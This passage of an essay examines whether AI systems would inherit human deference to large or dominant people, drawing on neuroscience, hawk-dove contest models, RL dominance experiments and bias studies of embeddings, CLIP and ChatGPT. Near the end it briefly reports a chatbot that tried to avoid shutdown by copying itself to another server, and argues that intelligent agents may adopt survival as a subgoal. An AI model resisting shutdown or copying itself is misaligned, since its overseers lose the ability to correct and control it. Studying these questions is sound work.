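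An AI can, however, learn which men make people uneasy. One commenter pointed out that a person could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy to understand without using any of the mental machinery people use to reflect on themselves. An AI that had read enough accounts of frightened people could identify intimidating men in the same way. For the AI, "intimidating" would be a fact about human nervous systems, much like the fact that certain mushrooms make people ill.

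So Yudkowsky's distinction probably exaggerates the gap in concepts for any system that studies people closely. Studying people does less to close the gap in reactions. Another commenter expected a system that predicts people to represent human values explicitly, because this makes prediction more efficient, but saw little reason for the system's own values to be related to them in a way people would like. Such a system could also represent the fear of large men accurately without sharing it.

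### Where people's reactions come from

If concepts don't produce the human reaction to size, something else must. Steven Byrnes, who made the earlier point about saying "I'm hungry", proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, builds a person's concepts during life. The Steering Subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genes specify, such as the aversion to pain. Byrnes compares these drives to a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a learning agent and so shapes what it comes to want.

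The genes can't know in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to stand for "spider", so the brain needs a way to connect the learned concept with the innate reaction. Byrnes thinks it works like this:

1. A brainstem circuit detects a crude visual pattern, such as something small that skitters.
2. The circuit triggers a jolt of arousal and pulls the person's attention to the spider.
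3. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts go with the jolt and begins to trigger it by itself.
4. Later, the person feels jittery on merely hearing that there is a spider behind them.

Byrnes argues that people also have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. He suggests that meeting a tall person triggers arousal too, much as other animals size each other up, because the stakes are high when the other person could win a fight. In his model, arousal also strengthens the desire for the other person's approval. A single reaction to height could therefore make a tall man seem threatening and make his opinion seem more important.

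Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the detectors for people, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He gives the reaction to tall people only a few sentences and offers no experiment. Infants expected the larger block to win, but that expectation appears at about ten months, so it could be learned or could mature on a genetic schedule. The objection can still hold if Byrnes is wrong about the circuits, because it requires only that the reaction depends on something besides the concept.

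An AI would have that extra component only if its designers or its training supplied it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, who is standing in a queue. An observer with no social drives learns that Ahmed is queuing, that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but this makes the observer want to queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel some pity or scorn for Ahmed, or some urge to join him, and Byrnes attributes those feelings to innate drives.

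An AI of this kind that watched a thousand people step aside for a large man would learn that people do this, and perhaps what happens to those who don't. But it would step aside itself only if it already had a reason to, such as a penalty for collisions or delays.

Designers might give an AI social drives on purpose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says programmers can write whatever reward function they like. He is exploring versions of human sympathy and desire for approval, which he hopes would make an AI kinder. He would leave out spite and the urge to pick fights, and says we probably don't want status-seeking either. These drives would require detectors for human faces and voices, which ordinary machine learning can provide. Programmers could also use a video classifier to choose whose approval the AI wants.

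Engineers could introduce a size bias at that point without intending to. If they trained the classifier on people's ratings of who looks impressive, the AI might come to want the approval of tall men more than that of short men. The bias would come from the human reaction that the engineers had copied into the reward function, not from the AI's concepts.

### Kindness, fear and ancestry

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky discuss why people wince when they see somebody else drop a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and that this habit came to affect their own feelings. They argue that an AI can't use that shortcut, so expecting it to wince would be like expecting a robot arm to be full of blood because human arms are.

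Their argument is about kindness and empathy, and it is weaker when applied to fear of large rivals. They say kindness depended on peculiarities of primate history. But many animals size each other up, which suggests that this habit depends much less on special circumstances. It may need little more than a body that can be injured and rivals who might injure it. The door system has no such body, but a delivery robot does, and a large person could tip it over.

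The comparison with blood partly holds even for the delivery robot. Fear keeps an animal out of fights it would lose, and a machine could get the same benefit by estimating what it would lose in a fight. Soares and Yudkowsky note that humans use heuristics for many things a mind could in principle do by explicit reasoning, because the heuristics evolved before humans could reason well enough. Judging danger by height looks like one of these heuristics.

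### Two agents with the same forecasts

A small calculation shows how little a forecast can determine a reaction. Two agents walk down a street and meet a large stranger, then a small one. They agree that the large stranger has a 2% chance of attacking and the small one a 1% chance. Either agent would lose 100 units in an attack. Crossing the road avoids the stranger completely, but the agent loses 3 units by doing so.

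The only difference between the agents is that walking close to a large person adds 5 units of distress to the alarmed agent's total. Each agent picks the option with the lower total.

| Agent and stranger | Expected harm | Alarm | Cost of walking past | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm agent, large stranger | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Walk past |
| Calm agent, small stranger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Walk past |
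| Alarmed agent, large stranger | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | Detour |
| Alarmed agent, small stranger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Walk past |

Only the alarmed agent detours, and only around the large stranger. Its estimate of the danger is correct. Asked which man is more dangerous, both agents would name the large one and say he is twice as likely to attack, so questions about the strangers wouldn't distinguish the agents. If "reacting as people do" means giving that answer, shared forecasts are enough and the third step is harmless, but shared forecasts don't make an agent avoid large men more than the risk justifies.

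An onlooker could also easily mistake the calm agent's behaviour on the street for fear of big men. Suppose an attack did the agent 200 units of harm instead of 100. It would then expect 4 units of harm from the large stranger and 2 from the small one, so it too would detour only around the large stranger.

A better test puts the large stranger behind thick glass, which removes the danger without changing the stranger's size. The calm agent now expects no harm and walks past, however harmful an attack would have been. The alarmed agent would still feel 5 units of distress if it walked past, and the detour counts for only 3, so it crosses the road. (This assumes that its alarm responds to size alone. In people, alarm would probably fade somewhat behind glass.) To find inherited alarm in a real AI, researchers would need to vary how imposing an agent looks while keeping what it can do the same.

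The same arithmetic applies to importance. If one agent gets 5 units of pleasure from a large person's approval, it will go out of its way to please large people, even though both agents agree about how much influence those people have.

### Systems that learn by imitation

The calm agent is a reasonable model of an AI that learns from scratch through reward. Such an agent would feel distress near large people only if its reward function included that distress or if it learned from experience that large people lead to lower reward. Byrnes aims his objection mostly at this kind of system because he expects future AI to learn roughly as brains do, with no stage of imitation.

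Byrnes thinks current language models are different. *Foom & Doom 2* explains that when a model in pretraining sees that the next letter is "a", training directly gives it a tendency to write "a". Human imitation, by contrast, depends on what the imitator wants. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, but avoid it after seeing an enemy do it. A pretrained model doesn't need a desire to imitate, and Byrnes accepts that human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride".

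To show how much pretraining contributes, he gives admittedly invented numbers for the chance that a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by 300. If real models are similar, post-training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, as in the persona account.

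Yudkowsky denies that a model must be like the people it imitates. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* applies the argument about the actress to human errors instead of drunkenness. The same reply holds, since a model playing a nervous night guard would still make the guard's errors with real visitors.

Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two in a December 2025 talk on how human-like safe AI motives need to be. He works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Evolution could not make animals care directly about spreading their genes, because the animals had no concept of it. A model trained on human writing already has detailed representations of human concepts and characters, so later training can use them to shape the model's preferences. Carlsmith still thinks alien motives are plausible, because these systems are built so differently from people.

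Shared concepts may play a more modest role by making reactions easier to learn. A model that already represents "intimidating" doesn't necessarily react to intimidating men, but a few examples or one line of instructions might be enough to attach a reaction to the concept. An agent that lacked the concept would first have to learn it.

Later training can also have the opposite effect. Byrnes warned that imitation would matter less if developers greatly expanded training on checkable tasks, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the shift stated in its title. The objection may therefore become stronger for language models as reward accounts for more of their behaviour.

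This argument currently applies much better to some machines than to others. A warehouse robot trained from scratch to move boxes quickly would have no reason to give a large worker more room than his body takes up, unless encounters with large workers had hurt its performance. A door system built on a model of human writing might start out with the human habit of giving large people extra room.

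## The case that strategy, not inheritance, decides

Yielding to a large rival can be an AI's best move, whereas the two arguments so far treat it as a human habit that an AI either picks up or doesn't. An agent with no exposure to humans or their writing could discover by trial and error that it does better when it backs down from rivals who would beat it. On this view, an AI's treatment of imposing agents depends on what they can do to it, what it would lose in a conflict, and how the other agents around it behave.

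In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker analysed how two animals should behave when they want the same thing and differ in some visible way. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a rule of behaviour that no rare alternative can beat once everyone follows it. Better rules spread among animals through reproduction, and a training process that reinforces whatever scored well could have much the same effect in machines.

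### A contest over one prize

Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 2 points. Each can escalate, which means fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or display, which means posturing and leaving if the other escalates. The loser of a fight gets no prize and loses 6 points for its injury. If both display, each has an even chance of the prize, so each gets 1 point on average.

If the animals can't tell who is larger, neither fighting nor displaying is stable as the only strategy. A lone fighter among displayers wins the prize every time, but if everyone fights, the average result is −2 and displaying is safer. The population stabilizes when animals fight one time in three (the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury), which earns them an average of two thirds of a point.

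Now suppose that the animals can see who is larger, and that the larger one always wins a fight. An "assessor" escalates when it is larger and merely displays when it is smaller. The table shows how three kinds of animal fare against assessors if each is larger than its opponent half the time. The last column shows the results when size no longer predicts who wins.

| Strategy, played against assessors | As the larger | As the smaller | Average | Average if size predicts nothing |
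|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-fighter | 2 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Never-fighter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Assessors do best because they never fight one another. An always-fighter that happens to be smaller runs into an assessor that also escalates, and loses. A never-fighter that happens to be larger shares prizes it could have had to itself. (The general formulas behind these figures are in the University of Maryland's *Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, a set of lecture notes.)

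The habit of assessing size also starts easily. Among animals that ignore size and escalate one time in three, the first to assess it would average 1.33 points, against 0.67 for the others. This calculation doesn't depend on fear or upbringing. An agent needs only a way to compare sizes and a way to learn from the results.

### When size stops predicting the winner

Suppose everyone acquires a weapon that gives both sides an equal chance of winning any fight. An always-fighter now wins half its fights against larger assessors, so it loses an average of 2 points per fight against them instead of 6. Its overall average rises from −2 to 0, but assessors still earn 1. The convention persists even though size no longer predicts who wins, because anyone who breaks it alone gets into fights that everyone else avoids.

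A cue can settle contests even if it has never predicted who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker describe male swallowtail butterflies in California, which occupy hilltops where females come to mate. A newcomer retreats quickly from the male already there, though the owner has no obvious advantage in a fight. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness between its turns. When he released both on the same day, they had a long, damaging fight, presumably because each behaved as the owner.

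In theory, the larger animal could always give way instead. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6, this "paradoxical" rule is stable as long as the larger animal would win fewer than three quarters of fights. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that it occurs in nature, because populations are more likely to arrive at the common-sense rule that the smaller animal gives way. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* shows that if animals occasionally fight when they should retreat, only the common-sense rule survives, provided the cue affects the payoffs. Strategy therefore gives agents a reason to yield to stronger rivals in particular.

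Because conventions are stable, an AI may adopt human habits that it didn't learn from its training data. For example, a delivery robot might work in a hospital where smaller people usually step aside for larger ones in the corridors. If the robot goes first when it meets a large porter, they collide. It does better by following the local custom, even if all it has learned about people is who tends to keep walking.

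The theory also predicts when yielding should stop. If the larger rival wins three quarters of fights and the prize is worth 2, the smaller one should fight back once the harm from injury falls below about 0.67. Given enough experience, an AI that yielded for strategic reasons would start fighting back near that point, whereas one that had merely copied the human habit might keep yielding even when defeat did it almost no harm.

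Real rivals often meet more than once. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulates pairs of animals that compete repeatedly for the same resource. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the two animals were similar in strength. In most other conditions, the stable result was a dominance relationship, in which one animal regularly takes the resource and the other gives way.

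Hall and colleagues also simulated animals that could not judge each other's strength without fighting. Animals using the most successful strategies fought for a limited period, updated their estimate of who was stronger after each fight, and then settled into a relationship without fights. The length of this period depended on how damaging fights were and how unequal the animals were. This implies that looks should matter most to a strategic agent at a first meeting. If the door system had dealt with the 6-foot-4 visitor a hundred times, his record would be much better evidence than his height.

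### Dominance among agents trained from scratch

These models show that yielding can benefit the agent that yields, but not that a machine would learn to do it. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one would. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The agents were not trained on human text, images or ratings, and they were not rewarded for rank.

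The researchers put six agents into a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the program paired the agents at random, and each agent chose "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that met a dove scored 5, and the dove scored −2. Two doves scored 0 each, and two hawks scored −10 each. Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard algorithm (PPO) updated after every 512 episodes. The researchers repeated the training with 300 separate populations.

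The agents sorted themselves into ranks. One agent counted as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk in their meetings was more than 55 percentage points higher. Together, these relationships make up the population's hierarchy. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies out of 32,768 possible ones, and only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest ranked every agent in a single order from top to bottom. Only about 2% of the possible hierarchies do this, so the learning process must strongly favour them.

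An agent's place in the line, though, seems to have been luck. There are 720 ways to order six agents, and the researchers saw about as many different orders as they would have if each population had drawn its order at random.

The agents could not have used size, because they had none. An agent saw only its opponent's index number, from 0 to 5, and no agent was built to be stronger than another. To check that identity mattered, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the number with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. The study shows that agents can develop dominance without human data, but not that they would base it on size. The contest model suggests that they would have used size if it had been visible and had affected who won.

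The game also leaves the agents few alternatives to an unequal outcome. A hawk and a dove earn 3 points between them, while two doves earn nothing, so unequal outcomes are better for the pair. Taking turns would give each agent an average of 1.5 points, but they can't do this because they see who the opponent is and not what happened last time. With memory or a way to send messages, they might have settled on something fairer.

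Newcomers learned an existing hierarchy. When the researchers moved two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, the untrained agents developed dominance relationships among themselves. Typically about 80% of these matched the relationships between the agents whose index numbers they had taken over, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The trained agents kept playing hawk against the numbers they had dominated before, so a newcomer with a low-ranking number lost points whenever it played hawk against them. It probably learned to give way in general, including to other newcomers. An AI could inherit deference this way from other AI systems instead of from people.

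Groups of AI agents can also form hierarchies without any conflict of interest. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) looks for leaders among learning agents that share a goal. It measures how much each agent's action changes when another agent's situation changes, and counts an agent as a leader if others respond to it more than it responds to them, which doesn't require them to see it as a threat.

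### Three kinds of power

Chicken Coop agents are extremely simple, and more capable ones might find better ways to settle disputes. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, expects this. Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”* (2024), separates three things that people tend to run together:

- Dominance: the emperor Zhu Di ruled China from 1402 to 1424, and foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission. He often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs, so their submission did not get him a good bargain.
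- Bargaining power: Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion when it had 13 employees. He could get a great deal in trade, but few people had to obey him.
- Getting what one wants: in 1774 the farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and wealth, died of smallpox the same year.

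A similar range of visitors might turn up at the office door. The 6-foot-4 man is physically imposing. A small woman who owns the building can offer to renew the contract for the door system. A locksmith can get in without using the system.

Wentworth thinks people treat dominance as the main form of power because they have an instinct for it. He calls it "a simple evolved hack to avoid costly fights" among agents of fairly low ability, and guesses that more capable agents would rely on it much less. This fits the contest model well, since the assessor's rule requires only one comparison. His main argument is that hierarchies scale worse than markets. In a market, participants learn from prices what others need and earn money by supplying it. In a hierarchy, that information has to pass through the person at the top, who soon can't keep up. He points out that even fairly small companies have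 to wait for their top executives' attention.

Wentworth presents the claim as a guess, and the evidence for it is thin. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) comes closest to testing it, using 25,000 tasks, eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents acted but let them choose their own roles. It outperformed central coordination by 14%, while models below a certain level of ability did better under a rigid structure. Wentworth would predict both results. But the best arrangement also outperformed complete autonomy by 44%, and the agents formed hierarchies spontaneously. These hierarchies divided up work, and no agent could threaten another, so the study provides little evidence about dominance by force.

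### Threats between capable agents

Commenting on Wentworth's essay, tailcalled argued that Wentworth had it backwards. On this view, dominance should remain crucial however intelligent agents become, because defence, law and taxes all depend on it, while clever solutions to problems should matter less as intelligence becomes abundant.

The disagreement is partly about what dominance is. Wentworth uses the word for a ranking, which you can see in who backs down. For tailcalled, backing down is only a sign of dominance, and the important part is the ability to make credible threats. On this definition, one kind of power can be exchanged for another. A robber with a gun turns dominance into money, and someone with money can buy a gun.

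Wentworth answered that he had meant dominance as people intuitively understand it, and that the wider sense is just "conflict". He also argued that a threat of force need not produce a hierarchy. A government could use a monopoly on violence to enforce property rights and contracts, and otherwise leave people to deal with one another as equals. That would be a single layer of dominance with markets underneath. Tailcalled thought there would be more layers, because if the strongest AI let others commit any aggression that didn't threaten it, somebody would win those smaller fights and the hierarchy would repeat at lower levels.

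Another commenter suspected that Wentworth was relying on decision theories that, roughly speaking, advise an agent never to give in to a threat made only because the agent would give in. If all agents reliably followed this advice, they would gain nothing by making such threats. Wentworth said this was one possibility, but he would expect capable agents to coordinate without hierarchies even if it failed.

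Suppose two AI systems in the contest model could coordinate better, by signing a binding agreement to settle every dispute with a coin toss. Each would average 1 point, the same as assessors earn, so across a whole population the agreement would be no better than the convention. Within a pair, though, the system that always wins fights gets 2 points every time under the convention and would average only 1 under the agreement. It has no reason to sign unless the other system can offer something in return.

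Tailcalled seems to be right that coordination can remove the fighting without removing the advantage of whoever would have won. But Wentworth's narrower claim still holds, because a credible threat gives an agent a reason to respond to what another agent can do, but not to broad shoulders or a lowered voice once it has better information about the other's abilities. Tailcalled and Wentworth could both expect an advanced AI to give way to someone who controls its off switch, whatever that person looks like.

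### Yielding and wanting to dominate

Arguments about whether AI will seek power usually concern a wish to be at the top, but an agent can back down from stronger rivals without having that wish. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Natural selection gave humans and other animals a survival instinct, which dominance sometimes served. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

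Zador and LeCun conclude from Asian elephants that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The females are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. The comparison shows that an intelligent species can do without hierarchies in some circumstances. The males' behaviour also fits a strategic explanation, because they are competing for mates, which they can't easily share.

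One reply is that an AI could acquire the relevant goals in other ways. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's view that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will adopt survival as one. The article casts doubt on his example, a chatbot that tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and a company email explained how it might copy itself to another server. *The Selfish Machine* considers another possibility, that selection could act on AI systems after all. Developers keep and copy some models and discard others, although they select mostly for usefulness to customers.

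The Chicken Coop experiment is harder to reconcile with Zador and LeCun's view. Its agents had no survival instinct and no interest in rank, yet about half of them ended up dominating most of the others because the scoring rewarded it. Behaviour that looks like a drive to dominate can therefore come from an ordinary goal plus the right incentives. Zador and LeCun may still be right that an AI would not enjoy rank for its own sake. People seem to, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives.

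Zador and LeCun's argument does even less to rule out yielding. An AI doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid a collision that would stop it from delivering a parcel. An AI with any goal has a reason to be careful around people who can obstruct that goal and helpful to people who can advance it. An AI built as they recommend could be more deferential than any other.

### What would be imposing to an AI

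A visitor's size has almost no bearing on what the visitor can do to a system without a body. *3 Types of Power in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, traces bargaining power to expertise, relationships, authority, information and access to resources. None of these depends on height, and most apply to an AI as well as to a human negotiator.

Access is probably the most direct form of power over the door system. Someone with an administrator's password can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. If the 5-foot-5 visitor has that password and the 6-foot-4 visitor doesn't, a strategic system would treat the shorter man as more imposing.

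Computing power matters most when AI systems compete with each other. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), agents built on language models already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets. Some of these contests resemble what Maynard Smith and Parker call a war of attrition, in which nobody fights, both sides are worse off the longer it lasts, and the first to give up loses. An agent with plenty of computing power can examine more offers and hold out for longer. But an agent does badly in such a contest if it reveals how long it will hold out, so its rivals may have to guess at its resources.

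Legal authority works through other people. A judge may be small and soft-spoken, but a court order can lead to fines or force a company to withdraw its product. This is close to the single layer of dominance in Wentworth's example. An AI system might also obey the order because its developers trained it to respect the law, and then its obedience wouldn't depend on what the court could do to it.

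All of these cues create an incentive to bluff. Maynard Smith and Parker considered animals with manes or crests that make them look larger without making them stronger. In their model, a bluffer that acts on its real size never gets into a fight, because it escalates only against rivals that will retreat. If rivals can't detect the bluff, it always spreads. Detection limits it, and a population that learns to judge real strength can usually stop relying on appearances.

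Growing a mane takes some effort, whereas typing "I am the system administrator" takes almost none. A strategic AI should therefore give little weight to claims of rank that it can't check, and a lot to a password or digital signature, which it can check. Muscles are a fairly reliable sign of strength because they are hard to fake, but strength is mostly irrelevant to the door system.

Size could still come to matter through the system's reward, as it could for an AI built to want people's approval. If the company retrained the door system every month to reduce complaints, and its managers took complaints from tall, confident men more seriously than anyone else's, the system would learn to let such men in sooner.

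## Do models link size and dominance with threat and importance?

If the argument from human data is right, a model trained on human text and pictures should link large bodies and dominant faces with danger and rank, which experiments can check. A model that lacks this link is very unlikely to have inherited a bias about them. Finding the link would be less conclusive, because it would show only an association, not that the model treats imposing agents differently.

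### Measuring size in a space of words

The simplest place to look is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. An algorithm learns the vectors based on which words appear near one another, so words with similar uses end up close together. But a single distance between two words can't show both that dolphins and alligators are similar in size and that they are very different in danger.

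Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, found a way to measure one feature at a time. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction in the space, and that direction works as a scale of size. To place a word on the scale, one multiplies each number in its vector by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results:

size score of a word = word · (large − small)

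To make the size scale less dependent on one pair of words, the researchers averaged the nine differences between "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They built a danger scale the same way, with words such as "safe" and "harmless" at one end and "dangerous" and "threatening" at the other.

An invented example shows how the method works, using vectors of two numbers instead of the hundreds in real ones. Suppose "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (5, 2). Subtracting the first from the second gives the size direction, (4, 0). In the same way, if "safe" is (2, 1) and "dangerous" is (3, 4), the danger direction is (1, 3).

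| Animal | Vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Viper | (1, 3) | 4 | 10 |
| Horse | (4, 1) | 16 | 7 |
| Tiger | (4, 3) | 16 | 13 |

The horse and the tiger score the same on size, but the tiger scores much higher on danger. The horse also scores higher on danger than the mouse, although their vectors differ only in the first number, which determines size. This is because the angle between the danger and size directions is slightly less than 90 degrees. If it were exactly 90 degrees, the horse and the mouse would score the same on danger. In a word embedding, an association between size and danger would also appear as an angle of less than 90 degrees between the two directions.

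Grand and colleagues tested this method on vectors of 300 numbers that the GloVe algorithm had learned from about 42 billion words of web text. They asked groups of 25 Americans to each rate the items in one of nine categories, such as animals, professions or mythological creatures, on one feature. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation between the scale and the human ratings was 0.47. Adjusting for disagreement among raters raises it to 0.61. In the median combination, the scale put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance.

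The results were uneven, with a correlation of 0.94 for the gender of first names and −0.15 for the cost of cities. But the method recovered size for animals and mythological creatures, and danger for every category in which the researchers tested for it. An algorithm can therefore learn roughly how big and how dangerous people think an animal is without being shown one.

That still isn't evidence that the embedding links size and danger. Grand and colleagues compared each scale with human ratings of the same feature, so both scales could be accurate whether or not they point in similar directions. They report that scales for different features were about 85 degrees apart on average, which is close to a right angle. But that average covers every pair of features, including pairs unlikely to be related, such as wetness and religiosity, so the angle between size and danger could be much smaller.

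Linking size with threat may be reasonable for animals, since bigger ones can often do more harm. It would become a bias if it carried over to people and made a large accountant seem more dangerous than a small one.

### Big ideas and big objects

People also describe ideas as big or small. Psychologists use the term "semantic size" for how big the thing a word stands for seems, even if it has no physical size. In the Glasgow Norms, a set of word ratings, people gave "love" a large semantic size and "hush" a small one. This is more relevant to importance than to threat, because a mind that represents an idea's importance as size might do something similar with people.

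Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, gave 74 people and 21 models a set of 512 multiple-choice questions about metaphors. In a typical question, they chose which of three objects best completed "To roar is like a(n)...". The objects were large, medium and small in half of the questions and similar in size in the other half, which served as a control. The researchers matched the words for length and frequency and left out objects that were too close in meaning to the idea being compared. The table shows some of the results for the questions with objects of different sizes, where guessing would give 33.3%.

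| | Chose the large object for a big idea | Chose the small object for a small idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (text only) | 49.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (text only) | 32.7% | 35.5% |
| MiniCPM (Llama 3 with image training) | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.7% | 27.0% |

Several models matched ideas to objects much as people did, but a good score on big ideas alone can be misleading. Qwen-VL-Chat seems to do well on them mostly because it tended to choose large objects, which it also did for 45.4% of small ideas.

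Yao and colleagues conclude that training on images is crucial for a human-like sense of semantic size. Their results for two versions of Llama 3 support this, since the text-only version performed close to chance and the version trained with images did not. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained only on text, followed the human pattern at least as strongly as the humans did. Image training apparently helps some models, but it isn't always necessary.

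The study also tested whether simple classifiers could predict, from an open model's internal activity on a word, whether the word's semantic size was big or small. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% for concrete words and from 48% to 64% for abstract ones, where guessing would give 50%. The models do encode this information, but weakly in much of the network. Accuracy was higher for models with image training than for their text-only counterparts in six of seven pairs, though often by only a point or two.

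A last experiment comes closer to testing behaviour by having GPT-4o shop. The researchers built shopping pages for 200 Amazon products, each showing the same item under four titles. One was the original, and GPT-4o had written the other three, including one meant to be semantically big. When GPT-4o shopped from the text of the page, it picked the big title 47.8% of the time and the original 7.9%. When it saw only an image of the page, it picked the big title 25.3% of the time, about what chance would give.

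This result doesn't clearly show a preference for bigness. The big titles averaged 4.05 on a seven-point scale of semantic size, compared with 3.83 for the originals, and rewriting a title to sound grander changes much more than its semantic size. The experiment also concerned products, and a model could associate freedom with large size and hush with small size without having any view about which of two visitors owns the company.

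### What CLIP associates with a face

Researchers can use a model called CLIP to test associations with pictures of people. CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors in one shared space, which lets researchers measure how well any sentence fits any picture. Developers use it to search for images and to guide image generators.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested one version of CLIP on 18,000 computer-generated faces. The researchers made six variants of each of 100 basic faces, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and apparent race (Asian, Black or White). Each variant came in 30 versions that changed only the age, smile, lighting or angle. The researchers scored how well each face fitted sentences such as "a photo of a powerful person", then subtracted its fit with "a photo of a person" because some groups'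 faces fitted any sentence better than others did.

One of their word lists covers power and success ("powerful", "high-status", "dominating", "wealthy", "confident" and "competitive"), and another covers hostility ("threatening", "untrustworthy", "dishonest", "unfriendly", "unpleasant" and "egoistic"). Faces of Asian men scored highest on both, so CLIP can associate the same faces with importance and with threat. This pattern doesn't simply match the stereotype of Black men in the study by Holbrook and colleagues.

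The power list does not separate dominance from prestige, since "dominating" and "high-status" count towards the same score. The researchers also did not vary the features that make a face look dominant, such as a heavy jaw, while keeping the rest of the face the same.

Changing a person's smile altered CLIP's impressions more than changing their age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. The differences between groups were less clear in two collections of real photographs, where nobody had controlled these factors. Anyone comparing snapshots of tall and short men could therefore easily mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of height.

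### Do chatbots agree with people about dominant faces?

Chatbots that accept images can answer questions about a picture, whereas CLIP only scores how well words fit it. Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, showed ChatGPT pairs of faces, one that people had rated high and one they had rated low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness, and asked which face had more of that trait. Everyone photographed wore a grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The image files were not openly available online, so ChatGPT had probably not seen them in training.

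The science journalist Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* that ChatGPT agreed with human raters on more than 85% of 360 pairs of faces. Agreement was nearly perfect for attractiveness and somewhat lower for dominance and trustworthiness, especially when the human ratings of the two faces were close. In a second test, 63 people and ChatGPT rated 40 faces one at a time, only for attractiveness. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the human average, but this figure doesn't carry over to dominance.

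The 85% comes from an easy test, because the pairs set extreme faces against each other. It still shows that ChatGPT can identify fairly well which faces people call dominant. But ChatGPT could describe a face accurately without inferring that the person was dangerous or in charge.

Kramer tested whether one impression spreads to others. ChatGPT saw pairs of faces in which it had already called one more attractive, and had to say which person looked more intelligent, more sociable and more confident. In 92.5% of the comparisons, it chose the more attractive face for at least one of the three traits. This figure alone is weak evidence of a halo effect, because choosing at random for each trait would produce the same outcome 87.5% of the time. A version that started from dominant faces and asked which person was the manager, or which was more likely to start a fight, would directly test the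 link between dominance and importance or threat.

The study also looked for racial bias by pairing highly rated faces from one group with poorly rated faces from another. ChatGPT picked the face that people had rated higher in 58 of 60 cases. As Dolan notes, such a lopsided comparison would reveal only a blatant bias. An error like the one Wilson and colleagues found in people's height guesses would be far too small to change the answers.

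### Dominance in film scenes

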